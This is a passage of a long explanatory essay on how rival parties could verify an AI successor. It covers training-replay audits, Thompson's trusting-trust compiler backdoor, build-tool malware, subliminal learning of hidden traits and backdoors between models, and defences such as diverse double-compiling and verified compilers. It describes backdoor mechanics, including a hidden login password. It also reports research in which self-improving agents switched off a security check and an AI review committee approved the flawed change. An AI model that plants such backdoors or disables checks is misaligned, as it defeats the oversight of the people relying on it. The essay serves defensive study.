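Proofs would put A in a much stronger position. If a factory accepts only orders that come with a valid proof, it no longer matters which machine computed them, so B gains nothing by relaying a report from its back room or extracting a chip's signing key. Sable's proofs also rely on hash functions rather than the older public-key mathematics that attestation signatures use. However, a proof doesn't show that the input was true, and B's factories might secretly accept orders without a proof. The checking program could also have bugs. Anthropic's team used a proof checker to prove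 FlashProve's protocol correct, but Solberg notes that they only tested the programs that carry it out.

### Whether the agreed training produced the weights

All three methods can show that the machine uses the approved weights, but not where the weights came from. Since A can't read the weights, it may have approved them because it trusts the recipe (the training data, the training program and the starting point). In that case, A needs evidence that B followed the recipe.

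AFTUNE, the system by Jin and colleagues, can provide some. It divides training into blocks, each covering a few of the network's layers for a few steps, and the trainer commits to a hash of the state at every boundary. The auditor chooses which blocks to replay only after the trainer has committed to the hashes. If B trained the network for one more night, the final weights wouldn't match the end of the log unless B logged the extra steps, and replaying those steps would show that they used the wrong data.

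The chance of catching B depends on how many blocks it has to falsify. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues calculated the following:

| What the trainer does | What the auditor replays | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
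| Alters 10% of the weights in a single step | 50% of all blocks | 50% |

A should expect the last attack, since B has every reason to put its whole change into one place. The only sure defence is to replay every block. Rounding helps B less here than when the model answers questions. The changes needed to plant a backdoor were far larger than the rounding errors in replayed training steps.

B could also train the weights it wants and then invent a history that leads to them, with made-up intermediate states and data chosen to move the network from each state to the next. To prevent this, the rivals can commit to the data and its order before training begins. They should also choose the random starting weights together, because otherwise B could train a hundred networks honestly from different starting points and submit the one that most strongly shows the trait it wants. Even an honest run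 can pass on a hidden trait if the agreed data contains one.

Cryptographers are developing proofs of training that don't require replaying it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, it took 131 seconds to prove its part of the work on a 512-token sample. At that rate, a single prover would need about 8,000 years for a trillion tokens of training data. For now, such proofs can cover only a sample of a large run, and B could again hide its change in the rest.

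### Training it twice

A could instead run the whole training itself. A and B would start from the same weights, feed in the same data in the same order, each on its own machines, and compare hashes at the end. If the hashes match, A doesn't need B's log, because A's own machines have produced the same weights from the agreed recipe. This doubles the computation used for training, but that is a small amount when half a universe is at stake.

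The two runs must match to the last bit, since each step builds on the one before and a single rounding difference would change the final hash. Cankaya points out that training is harder to repeat exactly than answering questions, because some common training routines add numbers in whatever order they arrive. There are replacements that repeat exactly, and he notes that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. If the rivals use different chips, one must also imitate the other's rounding, which Cankaya's program does only for answering questions. They could avoid this by training in whole numbers or by agreeing on one type of chip, though sharing a chip type would make both depend on its manufacturer.

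They could also compare hashes every thousand steps. If the 41st hashes match and the 42nd don't, they need to repeat only the thousand steps between them to find out whose machine went wrong.

Comparing hashes can't reveal a fault that both runs share. If A and B build their training programs with the same compromised compiler, it could add the same preference for thumbtacks to both networks, and the hashes would still match.

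## How a compiler can hide a backdoor that its source does not show

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how a compiler can put a backdoor in the program that checks passwords, even though the backdoor appears in neither that program's source code nor the compiler's own. Security researchers now call this a trusting-trust attack. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had read of the possibility in an Air Force study of an earlier operating system, Multics.

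### Thompson's three steps

The attack starts from a program that prints its own source code. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives an example in the language Python:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The first half stores text under the name `s`. The second half prints that text, replacing the `%r` with a copy of the text in quotation marks. Python also prints the doubled percent sign as a single one, so the output is identical to the program. An attacker can add any other code to such a program, and the program will copy that code too.

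Thompson's next step shows that a compiler can contain a fact that its source code doesn't. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use each version to compile the next. Suppose they want their C compiler to accept `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, which computers store as the number 11. They want the compiler's source to include a line meaning "for `\v`, produce `\v`", but the existing compiler rejects that line because it doesn't support the symbol yet. So they write "for `\v`, produce 11", compile that and install the result. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so they can now change the line to "for `\v`, produce `\v`". The number 11 is no longer in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the one before.

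The last step combines the two. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. The first detects the login program and inserts a backdoor into it. The second detects the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces, which it can do because it reproduces its own text, like the self-printing program. The attacker compiles this altered source once and then restores the clean version. The added code now exists only in the binary, like the number 11, and the binary inserts it into every new compiler it builds.

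### Running the original code

In 2023, Thompson told an audience that nobody had ever asked him for the code for his compiler backdoor. Russ Cox, a programmer who had worked on the Go language, then asked for it and received 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Thompson had finished them by June 1975, and Cox ran them in an emulator of Unix from that time.

The code compares each line the compiler reads with a few exact phrases. In the login program, it looks for the line that encrypts the password the user typed, and inserts a check after it that also accepts the password "codenih". In the compiler's own source, it looks for three lines in a certain order and inserts a copy of itself there. If a programmer asks the compiler to display the source after its first stage of processing, where the insertions would be visible, the code inserts nothing.

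Cox then went through the attack:

1. He compiled the clean source with a clean compiler and got a compiler of 10,724 bytes.
2. He compiled the altered source with the same clean compiler and got an infected compiler of 12,918 bytes.
3. He used the infected compiler on the clean source. The result should have been 10,724 bytes long, but it was 12,918.
4. He installed the infected compiler, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

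The infected compilers from the second and third steps differed in six bytes, because each contained the name of the file it came from. One more round of compiling made them identical, and after that the backdoor copied itself exactly.

Thompson had tried an earlier version of the backdoor on colleagues at Bell Labs. He let another group, which was developing its own edition of Unix, copy the infected compiler. According to Cox, the group noticed something was wrong because the compiler kept growing as it compiled itself. A bug added one empty byte to the backdoor's stored copy of itself each generation. Unix rounded binary sizes up to an even number, so Cox infers that the file grew by two bytes every second time.

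The group eventually broke the chain and ended up with a clean compiler. David Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), states that nobody ever detected the attack. Both accounts can be true if Thompson correctly recalls that the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was.

A defender can't count on an attacker making the mistake of letting the backdoored compiler grow each time it compiles itself. The version that Cox ran doesn't grow, and its size of 12,918 bytes looks wrong only to someone who can compare it with the clean 10,724-byte compiler.

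### Why attestation accepts the backdoor

Suppose A and B have both read the successor's source code and the compiler's, and found nothing wrong with either. Each compiles the successor on its own machine, but both use a compiler that B infected years ago. They get the same backdoored binary and therefore the same hash, which they adopt as the reference value. At the handover, B's machine attests to that binary, and A finds the hash it expects.

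The attestation report is accurate, because the machine has loaded exactly the file the two parties agreed on. A better chip or a stronger signature would not have changed the result.

A signed record of the build doesn't help much either. Some companies sign a record of every build step to show that nobody tampered with the files between steps. But B could follow every step honestly and still produce a program with the backdoor, because the compiler inserts it during an ordinary step. If A distrusts the compiler, it can rebuild it from the clean source, but it needs a compiler to do that, and if it uses the infected one, the new compiler will be infected too.

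A could examine the binary. Wheeler considers it impractical to compare a compiler's binary with its source by hand, because compilers are so large and change so quickly. A superintelligent AI might manage the comparison, but it would also have to trust the program that displays the binary's instructions. Wheeler reports that Thompson altered that program too in his demonstration, so that it hid the backdoor, although the code Cox ran does not include this alteration. A therefore needs tools that the suspect compiler had no part in building, and the best-known remedy, diverse double-compiling, requires an independent second compiler.

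### What attackers have done to real build tools

The best-known attacks on build tools were simpler than Thompson's, and a clean rebuild would have defeated them.

In 2015, someone posted altered copies of Xcode, Apple's program for building iPhone apps, on a Chinese file-sharing service. Many developers in China downloaded them because the 3-gigabyte file downloaded slowly from Apple's servers. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reported that the altered copies added code to every app developers built with them, and that at least two infected apps passed Apple's review. The company's follow-up, *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps*, reported more than 39 infected apps, including the messaging app WeChat. XcodeGhost added its code only to apps, not to new copies of Xcode, so a developer could remove it by installing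 Xcode from Apple and rebuilding the app.

The attackers who broke into the software company SolarWinds installed a separate program on the machine that built its network-management product, leaving the build tools unchanged. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, this program checked every second whether a build had started. When one had, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original when the build ended. As in Thompson's attack, developers who read their source code afterwards would have found no backdoor. However, anyone who compiled the same source on a different machine would have got a clean product.

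Induc, a virus that spread in 2009, came closer to reproducing itself in Thompson's way. An infected program looked for a copy of Delphi, a programming tool, and altered one of its library files, according to iTnews' *Virus discovered deep in Delphi programming language*. Delphi then put the virus into every program it compiled, and those programs infected other copies of Delphi. Graham Cluley's *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses* reported that the antivirus company Sophos received more than 3,000 different infected programs in about a day. Induc still depended on infected programs finding new copies of Delphi, whereas programmers spread Thompson's backdoor themselves each time they rebuild their compiler.

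### Whether the backdoor survives a rewrite

Thompson's backdoor recognises its targets by matching exact text in their source code, so a small change to that text can disable it. If a programmer renames a variable in one of the three lines it looks for, the infected compiler translates the new source faithfully and produces a clean compiler. Cox's modern version for the Go compiler, which makes a program that prints "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead, has the same weakness. A compiler that programmers revise for decades would probably lose such a backdoor by accident, without anyone learning that it had been there.

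*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets around this limit because it works without reading source code. The researchers put their backdoor in strip, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished binaries. When NixOS, a version of Linux, builds itself from source, it runs strip on nearly every program, including each new copy of strip. The researchers altered one copy of strip, among the twenty or so ready-made programs the build starts with, and left all the source code and build instructions unchanged.

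Each infected copy of strip passed the backdoor to the next one, and the last copy infected almost everything else. The researchers built a complete graphical installer this way. Of the 3,791 programs in it that a user can start from the command line, 3,790 carried the backdoor. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions turn strip off. The installer passed all the functional tests that NixOS runs on it.

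Rewriting the compiler or strip wouldn't stop this attack, but the attack does depend on how the build works. A build that doesn't run strip would stop the backdoor from spreading, and a new format for binaries might too. The prototype also finds new copies of strip by their file name, although Malka and colleagues regard that as a convenience for the experiment.

A more capable author could make the backdoor harder to remove by having it recognise compilers by what they do instead of by their wording or name. It could then survive most rewrites of the compiler. It couldn't recognise every compiler, since mathematicians have proved that no program can work out what every other program does, but B would only have to anticipate the compilers that A is likely to write.

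Size is a more practical obstacle. Thompson's additions made the compiler a fifth larger, and they recognise just two programs. At present, software that could work out the purpose of an unfamiliar program would have to be a language model, whose weights fill gigabytes. A reviewer would be unlikely to overlook that inside a compiler, but might not question a language model inside a coding assistant.

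### When a model writes the code

AI developers already use models to write software, including software for later models. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes much of the code for its later versions, which people then review.

A compromised coding model could be harder to catch than a compromised compiler, according to *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025). A compiler's backdoor is a set of instructions that an analyst can find in the binary, whereas a model's backdoor is a pattern in its weights. The model might write flawed code only in files that carry a certain copyright notice, so tests that didn't include such a file would miss the backdoor.

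Roesner and Kohno tested whether a flaw could persist in agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. They took three agents from published research and had them improve themselves on practice tasks that they could pass only by switching off a security check. Later versions of two agents switched it off in all 30 trials on ordinary tasks, where they had no reason to. The third agent did so only after the researchers changed its built-in instructions, and only with one of the three models they tried.

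The agents kept the flaw when they went on improving themselves with clean practice tasks, and a general set of security tests didn't remove it either. Tasks that Roesner and Kohno wrote specifically against this flaw removed it completely from one agent and partly from the other two, but writing such tasks requires knowing what flaw to look for.

This attack was much less reliable than Thompson's, since many of the researchers' attempts to plant a flaw failed. It was also easier to see, because the models' weights never changed and the agents stored the flaw in instructions and tools that a reviewer could read. But one agent submits its changes to a committee of AI reviewers, and the committee approved the change that contained the flaw.

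### Traits hidden in training data

Models also write training data for other models, and a trait can pass through that data even when no reader could find it there. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
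2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal. When the effect occurs, it names cats much more often than before.

In the original experiments, this worked only if the teacher and student came from the same base model. A preference for owls didn't pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

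A toy network with two weights shows why it matters that a teacher and student start with the same weights. The network answers a question about numbers with its first weight plus twice its second. It answers a question about thumbtacks with its first weight alone, and a higher answer represents a stronger liking for thumbtacks. Teacher and student both start with weights of 0 and 0. Someone then trains the teacher to give a higher thumbtack answer, which changes its weights to 5 and 0. Its thumbtack answer rises to 5, and its number answer also rises to 5 as a side effect.

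The student is trained only to copy the number answer. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its influence on that answer, so one small step might bring the student's weights to 0.5 and 1. That step raises its number answer from 0 to 2.5, as intended, but it also raises its thumbtack answer from 0 to 0.5.

A student that starts with weights of 0 and 4 gives a number answer of 8, which is too high, so the same rule lowers its weights to −0.3 and 3.4. Its thumbtack answer then falls below zero, away from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, if a student shares the teacher's starting weights, copying the teacher's answers on any subject moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

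Later experiments have produced conflicting results about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but 12.9% of the time without them. The effect also vanished when they trained all the student's weights instead of training just a small add-on, which is a common way to save computation.

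In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find it when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was usually much weaker when the student saw only lists of numbers. Within one model family, 97% of students that shared their teacher's base model showed a stronger preference than any comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the student's starting weights and order of training data differed from the teacher's, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

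The difference largely disappeared when the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. Developers often train models this way because probabilities contain more information than the finished text. They can also contain the trait more directly. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the comparison, the student acquired much less of the preference.

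A hidden loyalty to B would matter much more in a successor than a love of owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to such a loyalty. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a question mentioned a woman's name, then trained students on lists of numbers the teachers had generated. The students answered in French to 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and to none of the questions with a man's name or no name. The teachers' rate for questions with a woman's name was 95.5%. The students had picked up both the behaviour and its trigger without seeing either in their training data.

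In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both cases, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. When students learned from the numbers alone, the French backdoor needed 50 times as much data and reached 17% at best. The researchers present these results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

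A teacher can also pass on a hidden trait by scoring the student's answers instead of writing its training data. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a student only on its own answers, scored by a model with a hidden trait, and the student acquired the trait. B could therefore influence the successor by supplying the model that grades it.

The comparison with Thompson's compiler is imperfect because his backdoor copies itself exactly, while a trait tends to fade as it passes from teacher to student. If each generation of students kept the same quarter of the French backdoor, the rate would fall from 95.5% to 23.5% in the first generation, about 6% in the second and less than 2% in the third. The trait can also change. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's favourite colour sometimes raised the student's liking for a different colour by more than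 its liking for the original. But none of these teachers was trying to pass on a trait, and B's old agent could choose its data to make the transfer as strong as possible.

The models also differ from the compiler in that their source is contaminated, which is worse for A. Thompson's source code is clean, so a clean compiler turns it into a clean program. But a model's source includes its training data, which here contains the trait, so even if A repeats the whole training on its own machines with software it trusts, it will get the same contaminated weights as B, with the same hash.

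A can search the finished weights for signs of a trait. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a way to detect and block the transfer without making the student worse at its task. Both results are encouraging, but the traits were mostly simple, such as a favourite animal. A loyalty that B designed to stay hidden could be much harder to find.

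The rivals can also make the transfer less likely by choosing the successor's random starting weights together, as they should anyway, so that the successor doesn't share a starting point with B's old agent. Tang and colleagues found some transfer even without a shared starting point, so the rivals should also keep both old agents from writing the training data, supplying probabilities for it or grading the successor's answers.

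## Rebuilding software without trusting one compiler

A compiler backdoor like Thompson's survives only as long as people build each new compiler with the old one. A can break that chain of builds by using a second compiler that B never touched. The programmer Henry Spencer suggested this in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed it into a full procedure, named it diverse double-compiling and gave the first public demonstration.

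### Compiling the compiler twice

Suppose B supplies the binary of a C compiler, along with the source code it supposedly came from. A also has a C compiler that it wrote itself. A then takes four steps:

1. Rebuild: A compiles the source with B's compiler. The result should be identical to B's binary. If it isn't, A is missing some detail of how B built it and has to find that detail first. An infected compiler passes this step, because it copies its backdoor.
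2. First compilation: A compiles the same source with its own compiler. Call the result stage 1.
3. Second compilation: A uses stage 1 to compile the source again. Call the result stage 2.
4. Comparison: A compares stage 2 with B's binary, bit by bit.

Stage 1 will be very different from B's binary because the two compilers generate different machine instructions. But if B is honest, both are translations of the same source and should behave the same way. Wheeler's example is a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers turn it into different binaries, and both binaries print 4. In A's test, the program is itself a compiler, so its output is another binary. Stage 1 and an honest compiler from B must therefore produce identical files when they compile the same source. B's compiler never runs in the second and third steps, so it cannot insert anything.

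Thompson's infected compiler, at 12,918 bytes against the clean one's 10,724, would fail this test. A learns nothing from the first step, because the infected compiler reproduces itself. A's own compiler then produces stage 1, which might be 15,000 bytes long but has no backdoor. When stage 1 compiles the clean source, it produces the same 10,724 bytes as the clean compiler would, which is 2,194 bytes shorter than the suspect binary.

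If an older version of the compiler built B's binary, A compiles the older source in the second step and the newer source in the third.

### What the proof assumes

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove two main results. The first is that if stage 2 matches the suspect binary, that binary corresponds to its source. The second is that a compiler that has not been tampered with will always match stage 2, under conditions that usually hold. The results rest on three main assumptions.

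The two compilers must not share a backdoor. A's compiler may contain other backdoors, as long as none of them changes this result in the way B's does. The same condition applies to the computer on which A runs the test and to the program that compares the files.

A's compiler must also treat the source as its authors meant it. In the C of 1975, `x=-1` subtracted 1 from x, whereas in today's C it sets x to −1. A modern compiler could accept that line in Thompson's source and compile it incorrectly without warning. A would have to translate such lines into modern C first or write a compiler for the old dialect.

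Finally, the compiler under test must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. A compiler fails this condition if it writes the time of day or stray data from memory into its output.

A's compiler can be slow and produce slow code, and it needs to handle only the features that one program uses. Wheeler points out that it can also be secret. To defeat the test, B would have to plant a matching backdoor in A's compiler before A used it, and B can't do that without knowing the compiler exists.

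### What a mismatch means

A mismatch shows that at least one assumption failed, but not which one. The cause can be innocent, as it was in Wheeler's first experiment. He tested tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler, and the files didn't match. After a long search, he found two bugs. One made tcc use a longer form of certain instructions when it compiled itself, though the instructions still did the same thing. The other occurred when tcc stored a 10-byte number in a 12-byte space without setting the last two bytes, so their values could vary. Once he worked around both bugs, the files were identical.

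For a test with a real backdoor, Wheeler used two Lisp compilers written by the researcher Wolfgang Goerigk, one clean and one malicious. Like Thompson's, the malicious compiler could rebuild itself from the clean compiler's source. Diverse double-compiling produced a mismatch, but somebody had to read the differences to learn that the cause was malicious code, which looked for a login program and treated it specially.

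To test the method on a large compiler, he applied it to GCC, using a compiler from Intel as the second one. The first attempts failed here too. GCC's binary included the name of the folder in which he had built it, and its build procedure skipped a library it was supposed to rebuild, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two different compilers. With those problems fixed, every file matched. He and a colleague had earlier tried to reproduce the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but had to give up because Fedora's developers hadn't recorded enough about how they built it.

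B could exploit this ambiguity by blaming every mismatch on a bug. But A doesn't have to determine whether that's true. It can reject B's binary and use stage 2, which was built from the same source without B's compiler.

A match shows that the binary contains nothing that isn't in the source, but the source itself may contain a backdoor written to look like an ordinary mistake. Programmers hold contests for writing such code. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which B adds a self-copying backdoor to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from the source of version 3. If B used version 2 to build version 3, the backdoor is still in the binary of version 3, and an inspector who read only the sources of versions 1 and 3 would find nothing. A therefore has to run the test on each new version before anyone compiles with it.

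### Builds that anyone can repeat

Wheeler's trouble with Fedora was typical of its time. Most software came out slightly different each time someone built it, so nobody could check a binary by rebuilding it. The Reproducible Builds project has worked on this problem since about 2013. It defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, lists timestamps and folder names as the most common obstacles.

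Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, is now close to this goal. Levsen runs a service that rebuilds each package Debian distributes and compares the result with the published one. In May 2026, 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors matched in the version Debian was preparing for release, and 512 source packages failed. In the current stable version, 95.6% matched. That month, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages that fail the test and existing ones that used to pass but no longer do. Packages that were already failing can stay for now, and developers can request exceptions.

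The software around AI models is much harder to rebuild exactly. Much of it is in Python, and Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from the main public collection of Python packages. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that two automated rebuilding tools produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. The researchers also wrote a program that accepts files as equivalent when they differ only in ways classified as harmless, which raised the rates to 60.2% and 78.9%. This looser test is useful for catching careless criminals, but a rival should insist on identical files, because B would look for a harmful change that the program accepts.

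Reproducibility can also be lost over time. Nanni, Malka and colleagues retested 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once passed the test. They could rebuild 83% of them, and 94% of those still matched, so about 78% passed a second time. Most failures to rebuild happened because other software that the app needed had disappeared. Rivals who want to check the successor again in a century have to store the entire toolchain as well as the source.

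A reproducible build alone does not protect against Thompson's attack, because everyone has to use the same build environment, including the compiler. But reproducibility provides the determinism that diverse double-compiling needs. It also exposes tampering on a single build machine, like the tampering at SolarWinds.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

A could avoid inherited compilers by building every tool from a program small enough to check by hand. Programmers call this bootstrapping, and they call the small program the seed.

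The stage0 project starts with a program called hex0, which reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments and writes the corresponding bytes. On a PC processor, the line `B8 01 00 00 00` becomes an instruction that puts the number 1 in a register. Hex0's own source is a list of such lines with an explanation beside each, so a person can compare the binary with the source digit by digit. Hex0 then builds a version that can also handle labels. That version builds an assembler, which builds a compiler for a small part of C. Later steps build tcc, then an old version of GCC, and finally a modern one.

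GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, adopted this chain. Its developers Janneke Nieuwenhuizen and Ludovic Courtès announced in 2023 that more than 22,000 packages were built starting from a 357-byte seed. At ten seconds per byte, a person could check the seed in about an hour.

Guix still ran the chain on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and used a prebuilt program of about 25 megabytes to direct the steps. Either could interfere with the files it handled. Live-bootstrap, a related project, can avoid the existing kernel by starting on a machine with no operating system. A kernel of a few kilobytes, written in the same hexadecimal notation, runs the first steps, and the chain then builds larger kernels. Live-bootstrap still depends on the machine's firmware and processor, and rebuilding software cannot show that the processor is sound.

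Even with a small seed, A also has to read the source code of every later tool in the chain, including several old compilers, because a backdoor in any of them could spread to everything built after it. Bootstrapping removes the need to trust unexplained binaries, but it leaves A with millions of lines of source to read.

### Compilers that come with a proof

Even a faithfully built compiler can mistranslate a program. If B wrote a subtle error into the compiler's source that affected only the successor's code for dividing resources, the compiler's binary would still match its source and pass every test described so far. Verified compilation addresses this with a mathematical proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning.

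CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has such a proof. It shows that any assembly code CompCert produces from a C program does what the program should do, as long as the rules of C define what that is. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, has checked the whole proof. The guarantee seems to hold in practice. In 2011, Yang, Chen and colleagues fed random programs to well-known C compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. They used about six years of processor time looking for a wrong translation in the verified parts of CompCert and found none.

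CompCert's proof covers an algorithm, but people run a binary. The proof assistant exports the algorithm as an OCaml program, which an ordinary OCaml compiler then compiles. A backdoor in that compiler could infect CompCert without affecting the proof. In 2022, Courant, Lepiller and Scherer addressed one version of this risk by writing a simple second implementation of OCaml and using it to apply diverse double-compiling to the official compiler's starting binary. The rebuilt binary matched the original.

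CakeML, a compiler for a relative of OCaml, does not rely on an outside compiler. Its developers had a proof assistant work out what CakeML produces when it compiles its own source. This is far slower than running a compiler, but every step is a small logical deduction. The result is machine code and a theorem that this exact code implements the compiler they had proved correct. Goerigk had argued years earlier that a proof must cover the compiler's binary to rule out Thompson's attack.

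The third approach leaves the compiler unverified and checks its output. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof that its C code follows its specification. Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended that proof to the binary in 2013. They compiled the kernel with ordinary GCC, translated the binary back into logical formulas and used automated solvers to compare each function with the C original. If the C code doubles a number *x* and the binary adds *x* to itself, the solver can show that the two agree for every *x*. If a backdoor made the binary return 0 when *x* is 977, the solver could give 977 as an input on which they disagree.

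| System | What the proof covers | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Translation from C to assembly code | The proof assistant, the OCaml compiler, the assembler and linker, and the formal descriptions of C and of the processor |
| CakeML | Translation from source to machine code, including the compiler's own binary | The proof assistant, a little unverified code for reading and writing files, and the formal description of the processor |
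| seL4 | One kernel's binary, checked against its C code and specification | The proof assistants and solvers, hand-written assembly code, start-up code, and the formal description of the processor |

The proof assistant appears in every row, and it too was built by some compiler. This is less of a problem for rivals A and B because the part of a proof assistant that checks each deduction can be as short as a few hundred lines, so each could write its own checker and run the whole proof through it.

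### One toolchain for each rival

Wheeler wrote for people who have to find a second compiler they can trust. Two rivals are better placed, since each has to trust only its own. They could proceed like this:

1. A and B agree on the source of the successor, the source of a compiler, and every setting that affects the build, such as folder names and dates.
2. Each builds the agreed compiler by diverse double-compiling, on its own machines, with a second compiler that it never shows the other.
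3. Each compiles the successor with the result and publishes the hash.
4. If the hashes agree, that hash becomes the reference value for attestation.

B could lie about its hash, but that would neither help nor harm A, because A accepts only a binary that its own tools have produced. B can protect itself the same way. A backdoor gets through only if it is in both toolchains and changes both outputs identically. The same reasoning applies when the rivals train the successor's weights twice.

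Debian already has software for a similar rule. Its repro-threshold package, which Debian (2026) describes as "threshold-based", connects reproducible builds to the program that installs software. If each rival had one rebuilding service and the threshold were two, neither could install anything that the other had failed to reproduce. Levsen asks his audience whether they really want to put all their trust in him, and is eager for more people to run rebuilding services.

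When the hashes differ, the rivals can compare the files from each intermediate step to find where the builds first differed. They should fix the cause instead of granting exceptions, as Debian does, because B could deliberately create a harmless-looking difference and use it to hide a harmful one. They can be this strict because they have only one system to build, while Debian has tens of thousands of packages.

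The two toolchains may be less independent than they look. If both AIs come from Earth, both probably built their compilers with GCC or one of its few competitors. If B's makers had planted a backdoor in GCC twenty years ago, the compiler that A "wrote itself" might contain it. Wheeler therefore recommends a second compiler that was not built with the suspect compiler at any stage. A could meet that condition by starting from a seed of a few hundred bytes. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs would find this easier because their galaxies share no compilers, but they would first have to agree on what a programming language means.

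Graphics processors are a more immediate problem. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of the tool that produces the final machine code for its chips, and diverse double-compiling requires that source. The rivals would have to get it from NVIDIA, write a replacement tool, or design chips with a published instruction set.

### What independence costs now

A second toolchain used to be hard to get, because skilled programmers needed years to write a compiler that could handle large programs. AI agents have greatly reduced that work.

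The best measurements come from MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research groups Epoch AI and METR. An agent has to write a new program that gives exactly the same output as an existing one. It can run the original and see some test cases, but it can't see the source code. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, when the full benchmark came out in July 2026, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run was a single attempt that cost $2,600. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the researchers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

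Some of these results may come partly from memory, since the original programs are public and the models have probably seen them in training. Epoch AI found that models also rebuilt several programs they didn't appear to have memorised. For A, though, memory would be a problem in itself, because a compiler that an agent has partly recalled from GCC isn't fully independent of GCC.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for roughly $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, but it relied on GCC's assembler and linker, and the agents compared its output with GCC's to find their mistakes. An infected assembler could put a backdoor in everything such a compiler builds, so A would need its own assembler and linker too.

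MirrorCode's method would also be a poor way to make a second compiler if the agent used B's compiler as the program to copy. The agent would have to match B's output exactly, so if a test case triggered the backdoor, the agent would have to reproduce the backdoor to pass. A's agent should instead work from the written definition of the language.

Otherwise, the job suits an AI agent well. The compiler has to translate only one program correctly, speed doesn't matter, and most mistakes that affect the result will show up as a mismatch. If A can get a usable compiler for tens of thousands of dollars, it can afford dozens, in different languages and for different processors, and repeat the test with each.

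Dozens of compilers help less if they all fail in the same cases. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had separate programmers write programs to the same specification and ran them on a million test inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. AI models show the same tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one large set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

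Wheeler replies that this evidence concerns accidental errors. Knight and Leveson's programs had to give correct results for a huge range of inputs, whereas his test has only one input, the source code of one program. Two programmers might well misread the same clause of a specification, but neither would accidentally write code that recognises a login program, opens it to an intruder and copies itself into the next compiler. He accepts that two compilers could share an accidental bug that affects the result, and that his test would then miss it.

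His reply holds for human programmers and for AI models that nobody has tampered with. But if B has influenced the model that writes A's compilers, the shared fault could be deliberate. Suppose each compiler has a 1% chance of carrying B's backdoor. If the chances are independent, two compilers will both carry it one time in 10,000. If half of that 1% comes from a coding model that wrote both, they will both carry it at least one time in 200, and adding more compilers from the same model won't reduce the risk below that.

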